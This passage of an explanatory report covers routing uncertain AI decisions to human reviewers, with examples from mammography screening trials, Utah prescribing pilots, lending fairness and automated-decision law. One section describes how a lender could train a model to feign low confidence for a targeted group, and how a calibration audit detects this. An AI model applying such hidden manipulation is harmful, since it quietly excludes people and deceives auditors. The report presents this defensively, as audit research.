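today's gain ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping that override. With two periods and one override, it is the average gain from an override in the last period, counting periods with nothing to gain as zero. In the last period, the caseworker should use a remaining override for any gain, however small.

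Consider two offices in which the average gain per period is 250 dollars.

| Office | Possible gains in each period | Value of keeping the override | Chance of using it in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gains | None (50%), 400 dollars (25%), 600 dollars (25%) | 250 dollars | 50% |
| Rare large gains | None (50%), 100 dollars (45%), 4,100 dollars (5%) | 250 dollars | 5% |

In the office with similar gains, any available gain exceeds 250 dollars, so the caseworker should take it at once. In the other office, most gains are only 100 dollars, and the caseworker should pass them up in period 1. Using the override in period 1 only for a large gain, and otherwise keeping it for period 2, yields 442.50 dollars on average, compared with 375 dollars for using it at the first opportunity.

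The contrast grows with more periods. Pokharel and colleagues calculated the best policy for 20 periods and five overrides. The caseworker used overrides at a nearly constant rate when gains were fairly similar. If a few gains were very large, the caseworker saved most overrides for the last periods.

They also prove that how often the caseworker should override depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If every gain were ten times as large, the value of keeping an override would also be ten times as large, and the decisions would be the same. So an auditor can't tell from an office's override rate how much good its overrides do.

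A caseworker who waits for the 4,100-dollar case knowingly leaves other exceptions with a default that is somewhat wrong for them. This is unavoidable if the number of beds sets the limit on overrides. If the limit exists only because a manager dislikes overrides, raising it would help these people without taking a place from anyone else.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers used their own judgment rather than a scoring tool, the researchers had to reconstruct a default rule by training a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

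Overrides shifted towards whichever service had recently freed up places. For each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would move someone from predicted transitional housing down to a shelter were 4.8% lower. For each additional exit from a shelter, those odds were 2.6% higher. Overrides from a predicted shelter up to transitional housing became less common after shelter exits and seemed to become more common after transitional housing exits, though the second result could be due to chance.

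The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. The model predicts that caseworkers will use more overrides early when gains are similar. But Pokharel and colleagues caution that the calendar results are only descriptive, because staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. For example, households that wait out a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday. The response to free places also does not establish that caseworkers were saving overrides, since any simple reaction to scarcity would look similar. The model is about how much a household gains from an override, which nobody observed.

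### Mammography screening in Germany and Sweden

Breast screening provides the best large-scale evidence on sending cases to people according to a model's confidence. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and most mammograms show no cancer. Programmes count the cancers found, the women recalled for more tests, and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. Interval cancers reveal some of the cases in which everyone was confident and wrong.

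The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction about the rest because its confidence was too low. Two radiologists still read every examination. If one of them judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists therefore recorded a first judgment before seeing the warning, although they could see the normal tags from the start.

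The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were to display only after reading the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on interval cancers.

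| Measure | Germany, with AI | Germany, without AI | Sweden, with AI | Sweden, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | Not measured | Not measured | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings per woman | About 2 | About 2 | 1.15 | 2.07 |

Both studies found more cancers with AI, and neither found a clear change in recalls. The Swedish evidence is stronger because women were assigned to the groups at random. In Germany, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. The German rates in the table are adjusted for this. Without the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group, so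 the conclusion about recalls depends on the adjustment. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

In the German data, radiologists and software caught each other's confident mistakes. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings after judging an examination to be normal. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases and found 204 cancers as a result. Nobody knows yet how many of the warnings they rejected were right. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal, which a system with no human check on confident predictions would have missed.

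Radiologists found those 20 cancers by discussing 8,032 of the normal-tagged examinations in consensus meetings and recalling 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer. The AI group as a whole had about 7 recalls for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, while the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But this estimate can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which take two or three years to appear.

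In Sweden, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI-supported screening no worse. Counting interval cancers as missed, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

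It achieved this with 44.2% fewer readings. The software saved about 0.92 readings per woman, so the savings in reading time alone cover its cost if it costs less per woman than 0.92 readings. Hernström and colleagues were still studying whether it is cost-effective overall. That depends partly on how many of the additional cancers would ever have caused harm. In Germany, much of the increase was in cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which never spread, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

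Neither study let the model decide alone. At least one radiologist read every Swedish mammogram and could disagree with the software. Radiologists were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial also changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of routing from the effects of marking the images and showing radiologists the risk score. The researchers intended the score to make radiologists more alert with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones.

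One kind of cancer may have been an exception to the improvement. Radiologists found more invasive cancers overall with AI, but they found only 31 invasive lobular cancers with it and 40 without it. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance, but a larger trial should check it, because the overall total hides it. England started a larger trial in November 2026. It is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost 10 million pounds, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

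AI can also select women for a further test after a mammogram has found nothing. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which looked at women with negative mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan. The software is used to find women whose negative result may be wrong, and the MRI provides information that rereading the mammogram could not.

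### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing a cheaper arrangement, in which physicians check less as experience accumulates. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that the system renews prescriptions by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

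In October 2026, Utah approved a second pilot that goes further, letting AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and review a weekly sample from then on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Physicians have to check a smaller share of renewals because the services charge so little. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's check cost $20, checking every renewal would cost five times Doctronic's fee. Checking a tenth of them would cost an average of $2 per renewal.

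The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. By the rule for audits that find no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 3% after a perfect record on 100 patients, about 1.2% after 250 renewals, and about 0.6% after 500 patients. These limits assume that the physicians notice every error, which is doubtful if they only approve what the AI has already written.

Random sampling afterwards has the same weakness. Suppose the system issues 5,000 renewals in a drug class and five are dangerous. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the five. A later review may also come too late to prevent harm, because the patient may already have taken the drug. A pilot could keep requiring physician approval for patients with unusual histories or drug combinations, however long the system has been running, and loosen the requirement for other patients.

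In a letter on April 20, 2026, Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state agencies' reply the next day (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state approved the acne pilot less than six months later.

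## Checking who is sent to review and what the law requires

A confidence cutoff can improve overall error rates and costs while leaving one group with far more than its share of the model's errors and of the waits for a reviewer. The overall figures do not show who is affected.

### How one cutoff can widen the gap between groups

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the running example belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority group, and the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone.

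| Bands the model decides | Majority: share decided | Majority: error rate | Minority: share decided | Minority: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 23.5% |
| A and B | 91% | 4.1% | 80% | 21.9% |
| A only | 72% | 1.7% | 50% | 20.0% |

When the model decides only band A, the overall error rate falls from 9.1% to 3.0%, but nearly all of the improvement goes to the majority. The ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's rises from about three to about twelve. Half of the minority also has to go through review, compared with 28% of the majority. In this example, the model's confidence separates right from wrong predictions well for the majority and badly for the minority.

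Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. They explain it with a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence if its prediction is right and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. Confidence here starts at zero for a coin toss and has no upper limit. With a cutoff τ, the model abstains on everyone whose margin lies between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the rest is

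accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

A higher cutoff helps a group only if it removes a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the model is right on 84% of cases when it decides them all, and on 96% of the cases it still decides with a cutoff of 1. If the curve is centred on −0.25, the same cutoff lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, a higher cutoff steadily raises accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

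A model can be confidently wrong about a group because it has learned a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed.

A group's accuracy can improve while the group falls further behind others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Jones and colleagues had the model decide only half of the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. They compare such results with a benchmark that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but selects them at random, without regard to group. In the lender's case, when the model decides 70% of all cases, the minority's error rate is 8.7% under the benchmark, far below the actual 20%.

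The pattern also appears in newer models. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. On images of birds against land or water backgrounds, with a target coverage of 80%, the group with the lowest coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, partly because the background affected the model's confidence. On a second dataset the shortfall was 6 to 10 points.

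Small numbers are another reason to expect uneven abstention. If none of three similar borrowers defaulted, a standard cautious estimate of the default rate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%, compared with about 1% if none of 100 defaulted. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted people in the Adult census data into sets with identical records. They found that 37% of non-white people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. They conclude that confidence cutoffs abstain most often on small subgroups, which tend to be minorities. But these percentages describe the data, and an actual model's abstention rates for the two groups could be much closer.

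### Evidence that abstention is often even

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on shortcuts, so their results show how bad the problem can be, not how common it is. Cooper and colleagues, whose ensembles abstain when self-consistency is low, report that unequal abstention rates are uncommon in practice. The Old Adult data were an exception, because the ensemble abstained more on men than on women. Averaging many models into each voter made abstention both rarer and more equal. On 244,107 New York mortgage records, abstention rates were roughly equal for Hispanic and other applicants.

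Equal abstention rates do not guarantee equal accuracy, though. On the mortgage data, the averaged ensemble lowered the false-negative rate from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for other applicants, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 points. On Old Adult, the simpler ensemble abstained much more on men than on women but narrowed the gap in false-negative rates from 6.3 to 4.1 points. An auditor therefore needs both the abstention rate and the error rate for each group.

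*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions. When the models abstained on about 20% of cases overall, the abstention rate was 19–22% for female students, male students and those who had not specified a gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. The same system can therefore abstain at similar rates across one characteristic and at different rates across another.

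### What each remedy gives up

The lender could give each group its own cutoff, but it would have to choose what to equalise. To decide 70% of cases automatically in both groups, it would have to add 200 minority cases from band B, which would raise the number of wrong automatic decisions about the minority from 100 to about 150. Equalising error rates would be even harder. The minority's error rate is 20% even in band A, so the lender would have to send almost everyone in that group to reviewers.

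Another approach is to limit the difference in abstention rates directly, or to switch to a confidence score that depends less on group membership. Abstaining at random would equalise the rates perfectly, but the people it selected would be no more likely than anyone else to have wrong predictions. Sahoo and colleagues use this as a test. They mix random numbers into the original score:

new score = (1 − λ) × rank of the original confidence + λ × random number

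Both the rank and the random number lie between 0 and 1, and raising λ makes abstention more even but less useful. A remedy is useful only if it beats this mixture. On the bird pictures, an alternative score cut the coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points, which was better than adding noise. On the second dataset, the same score raised the error rate by about 4 points, and adding noise did at least as well for one of the three models. A designer therefore has to repeat the comparison on the institution's own cases.

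Improving the predictions for the badly served group avoids this trade-off. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the average loss of whichever group had the highest loss, rather than the average loss over everyone. Accuracy for the worst-served group then rose consistently as coverage fell, at a rate close to the benchmark. This method needs training records that include group membership, which many institutions do not collect. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend collecting more or repeated labels where outcomes are noisy. To observe more outcomes for an under-served group, a lender may have to lend to people it would otherwise refuse.

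Designers can also make the reasons for abstention visible. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) adds two fairness checks to an existing model. The first looks for rules that the model's predictions seem to follow. In the paper's example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of others with that degree, so the rule marks a subgroup at risk. The second check compares the person with her nearest neighbours inside and outside a favoured group. If the favoured neighbours received good outcomes much more often, the prediction fails the check.

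| Fairness checks | Confidence | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | High | Keeps the prediction |
| Pass | Low | Sends the case to a reviewer |
| Fail | High | Sends the case to a reviewer with the reasons |
| Fail | Low | Reverses the prediction |

The third row is valuable for exceptions because some confident predictions go to a reviewer, along with the reason for the review. The last row is risky because low confidence and a failed fairness check do not prove that the opposite decision is right. An agency could send these cases to reviewers too, though this would mean more reviews.

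### How deferral can bias the reviewers

Deferral also determines what mix of cases reviewers see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a rare condition appeared in about 3% of the training data. When the model was set to decide 90% of cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the X-rays showing the rare condition.

They then tested how such a skewed mix affects people by having 226 participants each sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw equal numbers of both, and others saw 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the mix was even, but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. They also classified a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies correctly when those were the majority.

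The opposite happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss the rare item. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after repeating the same answer many times. In the skewed groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so trained caseworkers may behave differently. But if 90 of 100 deferred claimants qualified for a benefit and accuracy fell by the same ten points, the office would wrongly refuse nine more of them. The office could warn reviewers that the mix is uneven, or add randomly chosen files to the queue.

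### Review as a burden

Manual review disadvantages applicants even when it is accurate. Sargeant and colleagues point out that applicants whom a model sends to manual review wait longer and depend on the habits of one loan officer, while others get a quick and consistent decision. Two people with similar finances can end up in different processes because the lender has less data about the group one of them belongs to.

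Whether review helps a group overall depends on how well reviewers judge its members and how many people drop out. In the example, the model would be wrong about 27% of the 500 minority applicants in bands B and C. If reviewers were wrong about only 15%, review could prevent 60 errors. But if a tenth of these applicants give up when the lender asks for more documents, 50 people leave without a decision and the lender records no refusals for them. An auditor should compare waiting times, document requests and withdrawals between groups, and check whether different reviewers give different answers on similar files.

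Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for some groups than others may still be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Their argument depends on the review being a real attempt to reach a better decision.

### Feigned uncertainty

A dishonest institution can use review to get rid of people it doesn't want to serve. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a slow, demanding review. Many give up, so regulators see few refusals.

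The researchers show that a lender could build this into its model. During training, the model learns normally from most people. For the targeted group, it learns to give the right answer with artificially low confidence. With C possible outcomes, its target probabilities are

- true outcome: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- each other outcome: (1 − ε)/C

With two outcomes and ε at 0.2, the model learns to give the true outcome a probability of only 60%. If the lender abstains when the model's confidence is below 70%, it will abstain on nearly everyone in the group.

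They tested this on credit data, targeting people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after. Accuracy for the targeted people stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Checking calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model's confidence is about 60% for people it nearly always classifies correctly. The auditor has to check each confidence level separately. In the credit test, the overall calibration error rose from 0.009 to only 0.029, which many auditors would accept, but the error at the targeted confidence level was 0.11.

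The lender could still lie about its confidence scores. The proposed check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Without showing the auditor its deployed model, the lender proves that the model produced the scores on the auditor's test cases and that the calibration error at every confidence level is below a set limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per test case for the credit model, but more than five minutes for a large image model.

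The check works only if the auditor's test cases include enough people from the targeted group and their outcomes are known. It also can't distinguish fraud from an unintentional calibration fault, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. A lender could pass the check and still avoid a group by never collecting useful data about its members, because the model's uncertainty about them would be real and well calibrated. Comparing review times and withdrawals between groups could expose this avoidance, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

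### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

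In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having an employee sign off on each case is therefore unlikely to avoid Article 22 if the score effectively determines the decision.

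These rules cover many people whom a confidence cutoff would never send to review. If the lender's model alone decides the cases in band A, those 7,000 decisions are solely automated, however confident the model is. Anyone whose record is missing a fact needs a way to reach a human reviewer, even if the system has not flagged their case.

The United Kingdom has moved away from this model. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions by default and restricts them only when they use special categories of data, such as health records. The institution must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase. Sargeant and colleagues worry that firms will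 add a token reviewer to avoid the safeguards.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

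These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the main deadline for these uses to December 2, 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI took effect on August 2, 2026. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

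### Why flagging may be legally safer than withholding

Sargeant and colleagues argue that when a person makes every decision and the model only advises, showing an uncertain prediction with a warning is easier to defend under the UK's Equality Act 2010 than withholding it.

The Act prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty cutoff is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on data quality and how well the model fits. Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

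Withholding uncertain predictions could meet this description. If the model is more often uncertain about members of a minority, they will more often get an unaided decision from a single official. The institution can reply that it wants to reduce errors, but it would have to show that unaided decisions are better and that less restrictive measures would not work. The alternatives include recalibrating the model, setting cutoffs by group and showing the prediction with a warning. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction.

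This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and it depends on how officials respond to flags. If flags lead them to refuse more people from one group, flagging could be unlawful too. Separate cutoffs that openly depend on race or sex might count as direct discrimination against the people they disadvantage.

Public bodies have to investigate such effects before they use a system. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove bias. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within groups before it buys a tool. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

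### Rules in the United States

American rules differ by state and by type of decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge but limited how judges could use risk scores. A score may not be the determining factor in a sentence, and it must come with five written warnings, including one that it may misclassify minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score may still anchor their judgment.

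California has a stricter rule for medical care. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by state-regulated health insurers may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its conclusions solely on data about a group. The law comes close to protecting patients who are exceptions, although it does not ensure that the professional has enough time to identify them.

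Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Someone who received an adverse decision would get reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, to leave time for revisions, so an institution should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

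### The case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none of them justifies one. The grounds are accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, individual consideration, and effects on society as a whole. People already shape a machine's decisions when they design it, so Huq thinks the dispute is about when humans should be involved. He also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and dropped an effective tool for locating defective water pipes, then found far fewer of them when people made the decisions instead.

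Huq would keep machines out of moral judgments and out of decisions that have no measurable outcome worth predicting. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. Statistical calibration alone would not protect exceptions such as the ten promising applicants in the admissions example.

The running example supports part of his criticism, because having humans decide every case in band A would add errors as well as cost. A right to request review would cost less, because only some people would use it, and it would still be available to exceptions about whom the model makes a confident error.
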